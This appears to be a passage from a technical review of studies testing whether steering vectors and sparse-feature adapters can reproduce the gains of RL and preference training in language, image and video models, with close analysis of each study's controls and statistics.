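The scores before RL come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, while the trained models sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities. This difference matters because sampling lowers a model's score much more before RL than after. In the later paper by Sinii and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 24.8% with greedy decoding and 14.3% with sampling before RL, and 46.0% and 43.8% after full RL. For Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, full RL gained 14.7 percentage points when both models sampled but only 6.9 when both decoded greedily. Much of Llama's improvement evidently came from RL making its sampled answers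 less erratic.

To find out where the gain comes from, Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector in one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where each vector has 3,584 numbers, training one in the best of the 28 layers gave a score of 40.1% with sampling, which is 87% of the full gain. Most other layers scored between 35% and 40%. No single layer matched the 42.9% from vectors in all layers, but several did under greedy decoding. Sinii and colleagues suggest that one vector can produce the right change but cannot make the model's choices decisive enough.

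A vector inserted in layer 23 or 24 scored only about 21%. The cause was a normalisation step in layer 25, which rescales activations before attention. A vector inserted just after that step did about as well as one in the next layer. A restricted run can therefore fail because of where it allows changes, even if a slightly different placement would have worked.

### A vector that says "To"

The last layer's vector is the easiest to understand because no later layer processes it. It adds a nearly fixed amount to the score of each possible next token, and in Qwen it raised the score of "To" the most. It mainly affected the first token of the answer. A nearly fixed addition can be this selective because the model turns scores into probabilities. Adding 3 to a token's score raises a probability of 10% to 69%, but a probability of 0.001% to only 0.02%. "To" is a plausible way to begin an answer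 ("To solve this problem...") and is much less likely in most other positions.

Sinii and colleagues tested this explanation by adding "To" to the end of each prompt and having the untrained model continue from there. Accuracy rose by 10–11 percentage points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector and roughly a third of the gain from full RL with sampling. Adding one word can hardly have taught the model any mathematics, so this gain must come from something the model could already do. The opening word explains the last-layer vector's gain well, but a separate comparison would be needed to find out how much of full RL's gain also comes from better opening words.

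The share that this vector recovers depends on how the models decode. It is 51% if both the trained and untrained models sample and 66% if both decode greedily. If the trained models sample while the untrained one decodes greedily, as in the earlier paper, the share is 24%.

The second-to-last layer's vector worked differently. It also favoured "To", but it promoted words about procedure as well, such as "calculations" where the model would have written "solution", and tokens that begin a new line or a comment in Python code. It did this almost without changing where the model's attention went. Attention outputs a weighted average of value vectors, with weights that sum to 1, so adding a constant *c* to every value simply adds *c* to the output:

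Σ wⱼ(vⱼ + c) = Σ wⱼvⱼ + c

When the researchers applied the vector only after attention, it kept over half of its gain. Also applying it to the values of a single attention head restored the rest.

Llama followed the same pattern less clearly. Its last-layer vector made "Step" more likely and recovered only about 20% of the full gain. Adding "Step" to the prompt helped, and under greedy decoding it helped more than the vector did, perhaps because the vector is still applied after the first token. In the second-to-last layer, no single attention head accounted for the part of the gain that depended on attention.

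Vectors in different layers also reached similar scores through different changes. A shift introduced early in the network was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for much later layers. By the end of Qwen, the average shifts from all the earlier layers' vectors were fairly similar, with cosines of at least 0.75, but the last-layer vector's shift had a cosine of only about 0.21 with them. The middle-layer vectors recover more of the gain than the last-layer vector, but they don't fit the conclusion someone would draw from the last layer alone, that RL teaches a model to begin with "To".

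Sinii and colleagues also moved vectors between related models. Vectors trained on the base Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the improvement it got from its own vectors. This suggests that the useful directions existed before RL and survived instruction tuning. But other transfers did much worse. For example, vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only 5% of the improvement.

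### Image and video generators

Meral and colleagues provide the closest comparison between vectors and particular RL-tuned models. They used eight public models, six for images and two for video. Two of the eight were fully fine-tuned, and the rest were tuned with LoRA. The rewards included OCR, which checks whether requested words appear legibly in an image, and GenEval, which checks for requested objects and their arrangement. Others, PickScore and the two HPS scores, predict which images people prefer.

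The researchers fitted more than one vector per layer, for a total of 188 in the image generator SD3.5-M. Text and image tokens had separate vectors, as did the early and late steps of generation. Diffusion models often make one prediction with the prompt and one without, then exaggerate the difference, so each of these passes also had its own vectors.

As a baseline, Meral and colleagues averaged the differences between the RL-tuned and original models' activations and added those averages instead. The table gives the share of the reward gain that each method recovered:

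| Model and reward | Average difference | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M, PickScore without a penalty for drifting from the original | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M, OCR | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M, GenEval | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev, HPSv2.1 | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1 (video), HPSv3 | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 (video), visual puzzles | 60.8% | 89.8% |

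The vectors are meant to copy the RL-tuned model's predictions, so a share above 100%, which means scoring higher than that model, is also a discrepancy. The video results are less certain than the image results because Meral and colleagues examined six RL-tuned video models and used only the two that clearly improved on the measured reward.

The average difference did poorly for different reasons on different rewards. For PickScore, it pointed in nearly the right direction but was too small. For OCR, most of the useful change was in other directions. The part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to the average difference retained 96% of their gain by itself.

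The fitted vectors also reproduced side effects of RL. RL on PickScore reduced the variation in colour to 55.0% of the original, and the vectors reduced it to 54.2%. The variety among images for the same prompt fell to 51.7% with RL and 52.2% with the vectors. This match is less surprising than it would be for vectors trained on the reward, because these vectors were fitted to the predictions that produce the side effects. It still rules out that the vectors raise the reward in some unrelated way, such as by making images brighter.

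Another control tested whether vectors can reproduce any small weight change equally well. The researchers replaced part of each LoRA with random numbers, scaled so that it changed the model's predictions by a similar or somewhat larger amount, and fitted vectors to the result. The vectors removed 44.0% of the squared error for the randomized PickScore model and 32.6% for the randomized OCR model, compared with 86.5% and 68.8% for the original models. Fixed vectors therefore capture something specific to the changes RL made.

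The vectors that Meral and colleagues trained from zero on the reward recovered 103.6% of RL's PickScore gain and 104.6% of its OCR gain. In a study, 25 raters preferred the resulting images to the original model's 62–65% of the time and to the RL-tuned models' 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split.

### Do the vectors solve the same prompts?

Meral and colleagues also compared individual images, each generated from a prompt and a random seed, which sets the starting noise. For 1,382 prompt-seed pairs, the original model failed on OCR and the RL-tuned model succeeded. The fitted vectors succeeded on 75.3% of these pairs.

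Image generation is partly random, so that figure should be compared with how often the RL-tuned model repeats its own successes. When the researchers gave it the same prompts with the next seed, it solved only 71.6%. On GenEval, the vectors solved 91.4% of the combinations that RL had fixed, and the RL-tuned model with a new seed solved 93.3%. The vectors therefore reproduced RL's successes about as well as the RL-tuned model did with a new seed, though they had a slight advantage because they started from the same noise as the original success.

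On the 1,017 OCR combinations that both the original and RL-tuned models failed, the vectors solved only 27.3%. If the vectors' successes had been unrelated to the RL-tuned model's, they would have solved about 55% of both groups. Some of the overlap must occur because certain prompts are easier for any model. The comparison with a new seed partly accounts for this, but a second model trained separately on the same reward would be a better control.

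The test also can't show that the change has to be constant. A LoRA's effect can vary with the input, yet one with as many trainable parameters as the vectors, fitted in the same way, solved 90.6% of the GenEval combinations, nearly the same share as the vectors.

### Do they work by the same route?

The vectors contain no information about the prompt, so the original model must turn the same shift into different improvements for different prompts. Attention is one place where this can happen. In SD3.5-M, each image token divides its attention between text tokens and image tokens. If a vector δ shifts every text token's key, and *m* is the share of attention that an image token with query *q* gives to text, the new share m′ satisfies

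m′ / (1 − m′) = [m / (1 − m)] · exp(q·δ / √d)

where *d* is the length of the query. Suppose two image tokens each give text 20% of their attention. If the exponential factor is 2 for the first, its share rises to 33%. If the second token's query is perpendicular to δ, its share stays at 20%.

Meral and colleagues tested whether the gain depends on this route by having the image tokens read the text keys and values of the original model, with everything else unchanged. The vectors then kept only 20.5% of their OCR gain and 10.5% of their PickScore gain, and the RL-tuned models kept 26.4% and 24.5%. When they blocked the opposite route, by which text tokens read from image tokens, at least 84.4% of the gain remained in every case.

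A further swap makes it less likely that this is a coincidence, as it could be if any improvement in drawing text had to pass through the text tokens. The researchers replaced the text keys and values in the OCR-tuned model with those from the original model plus the OCR vectors, and the tuned model kept 95.2% of its gain. It kept 44.0% when they used the PickScore vectors instead. The OCR vectors had evidently changed the text tokens in a way that the tuned model could use in place of its own change.

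The swap is good evidence that the surrogate and target share an important step, but it does not establish that they carry out every step alike. Other vectors can produce a similar gain. Vectors fitted only to image tokens recovered 91.4% of the OCR gain, and two fits from different starting points produced nearly equal OCR gains, although their vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.33.

### Teaching a model something new

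Fixed vectors did less well when Meral and colleagues used them to reproduce DreamBooth, a supervised method that teaches an image generator a new subject from a few pictures. They invented six people, made ten images of each, trained a DreamBooth LoRA on each set, and then fitted steering vectors to the results. The vectors recovered 68–83% of the gain in facial similarity, while a LoRA with as many trainable parameters recovered 81–91%. Images made with the vectors often showed someone with the same general appearance but a different face. On four other subjects, the vectors missed details such as the painted face of a toy cat.

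The same-size LoRA had no detectable advantage over the vectors on the RL-tuned image models. The contrast with DreamBooth suggests that changes that depend on the input are needed for learning a new face but not for improving these rewards. But the experiments differ in more than the training method, because the RL runs rewarded things the generator could sometimes do already, while DreamBooth taught it faces it had never seen. To separate training method from novelty, researchers could use supervised training to improve a skill the model already has, such as drawing legible text, and check whether vectors can reproduce the improvement.

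### Does RL only steer existing abilities?

Much as *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* did for mathematics, Meral and colleagues hypothesise that RL mainly steers a model towards what it can already compute. Their results justify the claim that most of the measured gain does not require new input-dependent transformations. Full RL may still have learned such transformations, and Meral and colleagues do not claim that the RL-tuned models need the vectors to reach their gains.

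For example, full RL on mathematics might teach a model to recognise a mathematics problem and then reason step by step, while a vector might make it reason step by step all the time. The two models would score the same on every mathematics benchmark, but the one with the vector might also respond to a request for a poem with a numbered derivation. Because all the training problems were mathematical, the training would not favour either solution.

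Meral and colleagues found direct evidence that RL-tuned models do not simply add constants. They averaged over inputs what the models' LoRAs added at each layer, then added only that average to the original model. This closed 62.5% of the gap in squared error between the original and PickScore-tuned models, but only 30.8% of the gap for OCR. Most of the OCR model's change therefore depended on the input, although fixed vectors could replace it with little loss of reward. Keeping only the strongest direction of each LoRA matrix also worked less well than the fitted vectors, so the vectors are not just a compressed copy of the weight update.

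Other fine-tuned models may come closer to using a fixed vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined LoRAs in models that had learned to apply knowledge their training examples only implied. It recorded what the LoRA added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage. In nearly all the tasks shown, these additions lay almost exactly along one line, though their size and sign could vary. These measurements show what the trained model does, which can't be inferred from the success of a separate set of vectors.

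It is also unclear what counts as an existing ability. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.3% to 23.2% with vectors alone. It could probably already do much of the mathematics but rarely gave answers in a form the grader accepted. On GenEval, Meral and colleagues selected prompts that the original generator had failed with three different seeds. With a fourth seed, it succeeded on 14.9% of them, and the vectors recovered 97.7% of RL's gain on these prompts. In both cases, the vectors made rare successes much more common. *Label-free steering* (2026) rewards a language model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Since that reward doesn't use the correct answers, any improvement has to build on what the model already tends to produce.

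These experiments are less informative about abilities that the original model almost never shows. Clay and colleagues' work with partial rewards suggests that RL can build up some of these gradually, and vectors might do worse on those. The language models were also fairly small. The largest had 14 billion parameters and trained for only 314 steps, and longer training has more chance to create something new. All eight image and video models were trained with RL, so the results leave open whether fixed vectors could reproduce preference optimization.

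## What does preference training through readable features show about ordinary preference training?

On preference data, Ferrao and colleagues found fixed vectors much less effective than they had been on mathematics and images. Each vector was the average difference between a model's activations on preferred and rejected answers. The best version reduced the loss only 36% as much as an adapter whose changes vary with the input. A trained vector might do better, since they did not train these vectors on the preference loss, and in Meral and colleagues' experiments such averages recovered much less of the gain than fitted vectors did.

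Their main experiment used the adapter, which can change only labeled features. They concluded that preference training rewards presentation over qualities such as honesty.

### An adapter made of labelled features

Ferrao and colleagues froze two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters (2B and 9B below). They attached a public sparse autoencoder at layer 12. For an activation *x* with features *f*, the adapter computes an adjustment *v* to the features:

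v = ψ(Px + p), where ψ(z) = sign(z) · ReLU(|z| − τ)

f′ = ReLU(f + v)

x′ = x + D(f′ − f)

Training sets P, p and the threshold τ, while D is the autoencoder's existing table of feature directions. The function ψ sets adjustments smaller than τ to zero and shrinks larger ones by τ. Suppose τ is 0.1 and a feature has an activity of 0.3. If Px + p is 0.5 for that feature, its activity rises to 0.7. If Px + p is −0.5, the activity would fall to −0.1, so ReLU sets it to zero. The model then continues from x′ instead of x.

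The training loss is the preference loss plus a sparsity penalty:

L = L_SimPO + α ‖v‖₁

Here ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the adjustments, and α was 0.1 for the 2B model and 0.01 for the 9B model. On average, the adapters changed 95 of about 65,000 features in the 2B model and 58 of about 16,000 in the 9B model. Changing so few features makes the changes readable, but the adapter is not small. In the 2B model, P alone contains about 151 million numbers, over a thousand times as many as the steering vectors that matched RL on mathematics in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

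Ferrao and colleagues chose layer 12 for the 2B model because it gave the lowest preference loss of the four layers they tried. This selects for a surrogate that lowers the loss well, whether or not it resembles full training.

### What the preference loss rewards

The adapter's training objective is SimPO, a form of preference optimization that Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced in *SimPO*. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l to the same prompt, the loss is

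L_SimPO = −log σ( β [ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l)] − γ )

where ℓ(y) is the average log probability that the model gives each token of the answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The constant γ sets how far ahead the preferred answer should be. Averaging over tokens matters because a long answer has a lower total log probability than a short one, and without it Meng and colleagues' models produced long, repetitive text.

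Ferrao and colleagues used β = 10 and γ = 5. With these values, a model that gives both answers in every pair the same average log probability has a loss of 5.01. If the preferred answer's average is always 0.25 higher, which makes its tokens about 28% more likely on average, the loss is 2.58. The 2B adapter's loss fell from 6.99 to 2.58.

SimPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' average log probabilities per token. Suppose both averages start at −1, and training lowers the preferred answer's to −4 and the rejected answer's to −4.5. The loss falls from 5.01 to 0.69, even though the probability of a typical token in the preferred answer falls from 37% to 2%. Many preference methods discourage such drops by adding a penalty for drifting from the original model. SimPO has no such penalty and relies mainly on a low learning rate and varied data. Meng and colleagues saw no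 collapse in well-tuned runs, but they warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

The preferences in this experiment also came from a model instead of people. For each prompt, taken from a collection called UltraFeedback, a language model wrote several answers, a reward model called ArmoRM scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair. If the data favour tidy formatting, that may reflect ArmoRM's bias.

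### Removing the changes to style

Ferrao and colleagues sorted the features into categories, including "style" and "alignment". They then cancelled the trained adapter's changes to one category, left its other changes in place, and measured the loss again. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

| Changes removed | Features in category | Loss | Rise in loss | Rise per 10,000 features |
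|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B: none | 0 | 2.58 | – | – |
| 2B: alignment | 11,143 | 2.63 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 2B: style | 15,391 | 5.12 | 2.54 | 1.65 |
| 2B: both | 26,534 | 5.45 | 2.87 | 1.08 |
| 9B: none | 0 | 2.46 | – | – |
| 9B: alignment | 2,920 | 2.67 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| 9B: style | 1,889 | 3.21 | 0.75 | 3.97 |
| 9B: both | 4,807 | 4.10 | 1.64 | 3.41 |

Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment at 2B and 5.5 times as much at 9B, which Ferrao and colleagues describe as nearly 6. The 37 is imprecise because it comes from dividing by a rise in loss of only 0.05, and rounding in the published losses alone means it could be anywhere from about 31 to 46. The direction of the result is not in doubt, because the 2B adapter lost over half of its improvement without the style changes and about 1% without the alignment changes.

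A per-feature average is an odd measure here, because the adapter leaves most features unchanged at any given token. The average divides by the number of features in a category, including those the adapter rarely uses. It also can't be compared across the two models, because their autoencoders differ in size. Without this division, the style changes mattered 51 times as much at 2B and 3.6 times as much at 9B.

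The categories are not independent either. At 9B, removing both raised the loss by 1.64, more than the 0.96 sum of their separate effects. At 2B, about a third of the adapter's improvement remained after both were removed, so features outside both categories also contributed.

Ferrao and colleagues do not report removing an equally active set of features chosen without regard to style. That control would be informative because the 2B style features make up less than a quarter of the features but account for about half of the total feature activity when the original model is tested on mathematics, truthfulness and general knowledge. Removing the changes to almost any group that active might raise the loss a lot.

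### What counts as a style feature?

The labels come from Neuronpedia, a public website with feature descriptions written by language models. Ferrao and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek V3, whether each description was about formatting, and separately whether it was about alignment. Formatting included punctuation, layout, code syntax and answer length. Alignment included ethics, honesty, flattery, power-seeking and refusals.

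To check the sorting, one of the researchers classified 300 descriptions for each category and model without seeing DeepSeek's answers. Agreement with DeepSeek was measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. For the 2B model, it was 0.76 for style and 0.45 for alignment. For the 9B model, it was 0.46 for style and 0.55 for alignment. Accuracy looks better, at 84–90%, but labeling every 2B feature "not alignment" would have been right 83% of the time.

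The 9B style category misses most of the features it should contain. DeepSeek found only 23 of the 67 features that the researcher considered formatting, compared with 69 of 94 at 2B. Ferrao and colleagues tested how much wrongly included features could matter by assuming that every such feature in a category had no effect on the loss. This reduced the 2B ratio from 37 to 22 and the 9B ratio from 4.8 to 3.1. However, their losses imply a starting 9B ratio of 5.5, which would fall to 3.6. The calculation does not account for the missed features.

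This check also relied on the feature descriptions being accurate. One of the features the 2B adapter strengthened most is labelled "legal terminology", but it was the top feature for questions about Broadway actors, the names of American states and music from the 1920s. A label describes the texts that activate a feature, and may not describe the effect of strengthening that feature on unrelated text. Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, in *DSPA* (2026), likewise note that effective steering depends on a feature's causal influence and not just on how often it is active.

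Even with perfect labels, comparing these two categories would not show that the adapter relied more on style than on substance, because factual knowledge and specialist subjects belong to neither. Meng and colleagues also describe UltraFeedback as mainly about helpfulness, so features for ethics or refusals were unlikely to matter much, whatever the role of style.

### A lower loss and unreadable answers

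The 9B adapter achieved a lower preference loss than a model trained with full SimPO. Measured by the share of gain recovered, it would score over 100%. On tests that require the model to write something, it collapsed:

| 9B model | Preference loss | GSM8K | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 75.73% | 34.71% |
| Full SimPO | 2.74 | 77.78% | – |
| Adapter | 2.46 | 0.00% | 0.20% |
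| Adapter retrained without style features | 2.62 | 18.57% | 5.57% |

GSM8K is a set of school math problems. AlpacaEval uses another model to judge answers against a reference model's. When asked about Broadway actors, a model with the standard adapter ran its words together, scattered asterisks through the text and switched to Korean or Japanese characters.

A model can have a low SimPO loss and still write gibberish because SimPO scores answers that another model wrote. During training, the model predicts each token from the supplied text before it, never from its own output. Small errors therefore cannot build up as they do when the model writes a whole answer.

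The adapter's lower loss, 2.46 against 2.74, is also poor evidence that it optimizes as well as full training. According to Meng, Xia and Chen's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*, the fully trained model learned from a version of the data made for Gemma 2. Ferrao and colleagues trained the adapter on a version made for Llama 3. They probably measured both losses on that version too, which would have given the adapter an advantage. Their settings also list ten passes through the data, while Meng and colleagues generally found one pass best.

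The difference in the answers is much too large for such details to explain. According to the model card, full SimPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%. The adapter was scored by a different judge, so the figures are not directly comparable, but training improved the full model on the same kind of test that the adapter failed almost completely.

A model can still perform well when its labelled features are steered. Wedgwood and colleagues used preference data to choose which features to change for each prompt, without training the model or a steering policy. On several models, including both sizes of Gemma 2, their method improved results on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and was competitive on AlpacaEval. The collapse probably has more to do with how strongly the adapter optimized an unconstrained loss than with steering labelled features.

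Ferrao and colleagues' earlier designs support this suspicion. One 2B adapter reached a loss of 2.60, almost the same as the final version's 2.58, but solved 44% of GSM8K problems instead of 7%. It used a different autoencoder, allowed features to become negative, and changed 360 features on average instead of 95. Its autoencoder had no published labels, so the researchers replaced it with one they could interpret. Two surrogates with the same objective and nearly the same loss can evidently have very different side effects, and nobody knows whether the earlier adapter relied on style.

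### Does a diagnostic tool have to work well?

Ferrao and colleagues present the adapter as a tool for diagnosis, not a replacement for full training. This defence is reasonable, because a surrogate can be useless as a chatbot and still reveal a flaw in an objective. The adapter reveals one by showing that a model can lower this preference loss by changing features that mostly concern presentation, and that the loss does not stop the answers from deteriorating badly. But the adapter can diagnose full SimPO only if full SimPO responds to the flaw in the same way, and the fully trained model's good answers are evidence that it responded differently, at least in degree.

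They also argue mathematically that the adapter resembles LoRA. As long as the set of adjusted features stays the same, and ignoring the final ReLU, the adapter's effect is linear:

x′ = (I + K)x + c

If adjusting features changes an activation x to x + Kx + c, a later weight matrix W outputs (W + WK)x + Wc. This looks like a LoRA correction WK plus a constant, and the correction's rank is at most the number of adjusted features. However, K changes whenever the set of adjusted features changes, while a LoRA uses the same matrix for every input. The proof also leaves out the residual connections that carry x past each layer.

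This resemblance to LoRA doesn't establish that the adapter can represent other models as LoRA can, although Ferrao and colleagues draw that inference. An adapter that always outputs zero is also a special case of LoRA, yet it can represent only the original model. The results they cite may require changes in every layer, as they acknowledge, but their adapter changes only one. Even a true LoRA can reach a different solution from full fine-tuning.

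In a more informative experiment, Ferrao and colleagues retrained the adapters so that they could not change any feature labelled as style. With the 9B model, the new adapter beat the standard one on both AlpacaEval and GSM8K. With the 2B model, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 0.98% to 2.93%, compared with 8.48% for the original model, but GSM8K fell from 7.05% to 1.97%. The style features therefore caused some of the damage, though most of it remained without them. Blocking any heavily used group of features might have helped by weakening the adapter, so this experiment also needs a control that blocks other features.

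The same runs show that style was not the only way to lower the loss. At 2B, cancelling the style changes in the finished adapter raised the loss to 5.12, but an adapter trained without access to the style features reached 3.90, achieving 70% of the standard adapter's improvement. At 9B, the adapter trained this way reached 2.62, below the loss of the fully trained model. However, the 9B style category misses about two thirds of the formatting features, so that adapter could still have used many of them.

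Results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, modestly support the idea that the adapter's use of style made the models less truthful. When the adapter could not use style, scores rose from 56.1 to 60.1 for the 2B model, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points, but only from 62.1 to 62.8 for the 9B model. Ferrao and colleagues scored the models by comparing the probabilities of supplied answers, so a model can do well without being able to write a coherent sentence.

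The experiment supports the claim that preference training on this objective can lower the loss through style, but it doesn't establish that full SimPO does so. Full SimPO can change all of a model's weights, so it could lower the loss in many other ways. Determining which ones it uses requires evidence from models trained with full SimPO.

### Do preferences reward style?

Preferences often reward style, which would give full training a reason to change it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find which differences between two answers predict people's choices. On LMArena, a website where users vote between anonymous models, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points after allowing for length. Content also mattered, since refusing a request lowered the predicted win rate by 31 points.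 In several other data sets, the notable features concerned substance, such as whether an answer gives direct advice or takes sides.

Reward models can have similar biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models often favour long answers and bullet points even when these add nothing. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a significant length bias in every reward model it tested, but the direction varied. Some models that developers had trained not to favour long answers instead preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones. ArmoRM's preferences may therefore differ from the usual pattern.

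Suppressing one bias may also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a reward model relies on several correlated signs of quality, correcting for one redirects training towards the others. SimPO averages an answer's log probability over its tokens, which limits how much a model can gain from length. In Meng and colleagues' tests, the correlation between an answer's length and its average log probability was 0.34 with SimPO and 0.82 without the averaging. Training with SimPO might therefore strengthen a bias towards formatting, though nobody has tested this.

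### Style and substance after full SimPO

The fully trained 9B model's conversational answers on AlpacaEval grew by 17%, from 1,571 to 1,833 characters, while its answers on GSM8K and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, became shorter. The model card's win rates are corrected for length, so length alone does not explain the improvement.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) examines the same model's ratings on LMArena, which also publishes style-adjusted ratings. SimPO raised the overall rating by 20 points, enough to win about 53% of votes against the original model. With the style adjustment, the gain was 15 points. The adjustment reduced the gain in creative writing from 33 points to 26, and turned a 10-point gain in mathematics into a 12-point loss. This is the best direct evidence that style contributed to full SimPO's success, but it suggests that style accounted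 for only about a quarter of the overall gain. However, the ratings reflect what voters reward, and SimPO could also have changed the model's style in ways that didn't affect its rating.

Meng and colleagues tested full SimPO on four other models, with these results in per cent:

| Starting model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 28.1 | 22.2 | 40.4 | 50.7 |
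| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 40.5 | 35.3 | 66.8 | 68.4 |
| Llama 3, base | 46.3 | 31.5 | 45.3 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 68.7 | 50.7 | 51.7 | 60.7 |

The losses in mathematics look like a mild version of what happened to the adapter. Meng and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the training data and a mismatch in how the test formats its prompts. The gains on TruthfulQA are harder to reconcile with the idea that SimPO improves presentation while making answers less truthful, although a preference for cautious-sounding answers might also raise that score.

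Commercial models can also change style between versions. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. Google may have intended this change, and the comparison cannot show whether preference training caused it.

### Features before and after

Boughorbel and colleagues also looked inside the fully trained model with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It gives each feature a separate direction in each model. A feature whose direction has almost no length in one model belongs only to the other.

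When they compared the original instruction-tuned Gemma with the SimPO version, they found no features specific to either. They therefore compared each with the pretrained model and sorted the features each had gained. Safety features made up 16.1% of those gained by the instruction-tuned model and 21.4% of those gained by the SimPO version, a relative increase they report as 32.8%. The share of formatting features rose by only 4.9%, from 10.7% to 11.2%. This appears to contradict Ferrao and colleagues, because SimPO increased the share of safety features and left the share of formatting features almost unchanged.

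But these percentages are based on small counts. The instruction-tuned model has 18 safety features out of 112, and the SimPO version has 19 out of 89. Formatting features fell from 12 to 10, even though their share rose. The largest increase in share, 151.7% for instruction-following, reflects a change from two features to four. A second crosscoder trained from a different random start might not find the same features.

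*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that standard crosscoders often classify a feature as new when both models have it. Using the improved version it recommends, which Boughorbel and colleagues also used, the paper identified features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B that the pretrained model lacked, including ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. Chat training as a whole therefore changes more than presentation, but this comparison does not separate the effects of preference optimization from those of the supervised training before it.

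The failure to find features specific to SimPO is probably the most useful of these results, because it suggests that SimPO mostly changed how the model uses features it already had. The adapter can only make this kind of change. But a crosscoder that compares the lengths of feature directions would not detect whether full SimPO had made the existing formatting features more active, so it cannot show whether full training worked the same way as the adapter.

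## What tests would justify a conclusion about full post-training?

The adapter with labelled features showed that a model can lower the SimPO loss mainly through style. Ferrao and colleagues wanted to draw conclusions about full training, which takes more evidence. How much more depends on the conclusion. Suppose a company repeats its preference training in a restricted form and finds that the run mainly strengthened features for headings and lists. It might then make any of four claims, each needing more evidence than the one before:

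| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A model can meet this objective by changing its formatting | One restricted run, with a check that the features' labels are accurate |
| Full training makes answers more heavily formatted | A comparison of the fully trained model's answers with the original model's |
| Full training meets the objective by strengthening these features | Interventions on the features inside the fully trained model |
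| Changing the preference data would change the formatting | Full runs on changed data, or a surrogate that has already predicted such runs correctly |

One restricted run can show that an effect is possible, because a single example is enough. To support a claim about the fully trained model, the company has to examine that model, and the surrogate only suggests what to look for. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) includes a check of this kind. Its main experiments used LoRA to train students on number sequences written by a steered model, and the students picked up the trait behind the steering vector. With full fine-tuning, students still picked up the traits, but at a lower rate, so the LoRA results correctly indicated that the effect exists but overestimated its size.

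Either the third or the fourth claim can be true without the other. A company might accurately forecast how new data would change the model without knowing which features are responsible, or it might find the responsible features in the finished model without knowing what other data would have produced. The fourth claim comes last because testing it requires several full runs, while testing the third requires only one finished model.

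### How far apart are two full runs?

Two full runs of the same recipe with different random seeds end with different weights and somewhat different behaviour, because the seed sets details such as the order of the data. This difference is the noise floor, and any comparison between a surrogate and a full run has to allow for it. Suppose two full runs give the same answer on 88% of prompts and a surrogate agrees with each of them on 85%. The surrogate is then only 3 points short of what another full run would achieve. If the two full runs agreed on only 60% of prompts, an explanation of one might not apply to the other, however good the surrogate was.

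The size of the noise floor depends on what researchers measure. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter model with LoRA to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied more between three seeds than between any of the data sets or recipes it compared. By the paper's estimate, confirming the largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. The model reasoned in Greek with every seed, and the average length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, but the share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that the behaviour it measured varied little across five fine-tuning runs, even though each used a different sample of documents.

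Noise can also reverse a comparison between training methods. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model three times with each of several methods and tested it on GSM8K. A preference method called KTO scored 48.9%, 51.3% and 53.2%, while another, IPO, scored between 52.0% and 52.5%. With one run of each, either method could have come out ahead. For direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used relative of SimPO, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.6 points in this model and 2.0 points in one with 3 billion parameters. The second figure comes from only two runs, but it is a reason not to assume that a noise floor measured on a small model applies to a larger one.

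Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured the noise floor for changes inside a model. They used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions, repeating each method with several seeds. GRPO, a form of RL that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt, changed all the weights, while the other two methods used LoRA.

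The researchers then ran 500 ordinary texts through each model and recorded which sparse autoencoder features at layer 14 were active together with which features at layer 22. They kept the 10,000 strongest links and compared the lists. The table converts their similarity scores into the number of links that differ:

| Training | Links changed from the base model | Links that differ between two runs | Runs outside the noise |
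|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 29 steps | 294–317 | 175–194 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 161–171 | 151–165 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 161–181 | 154–170 | 1 of 4 |
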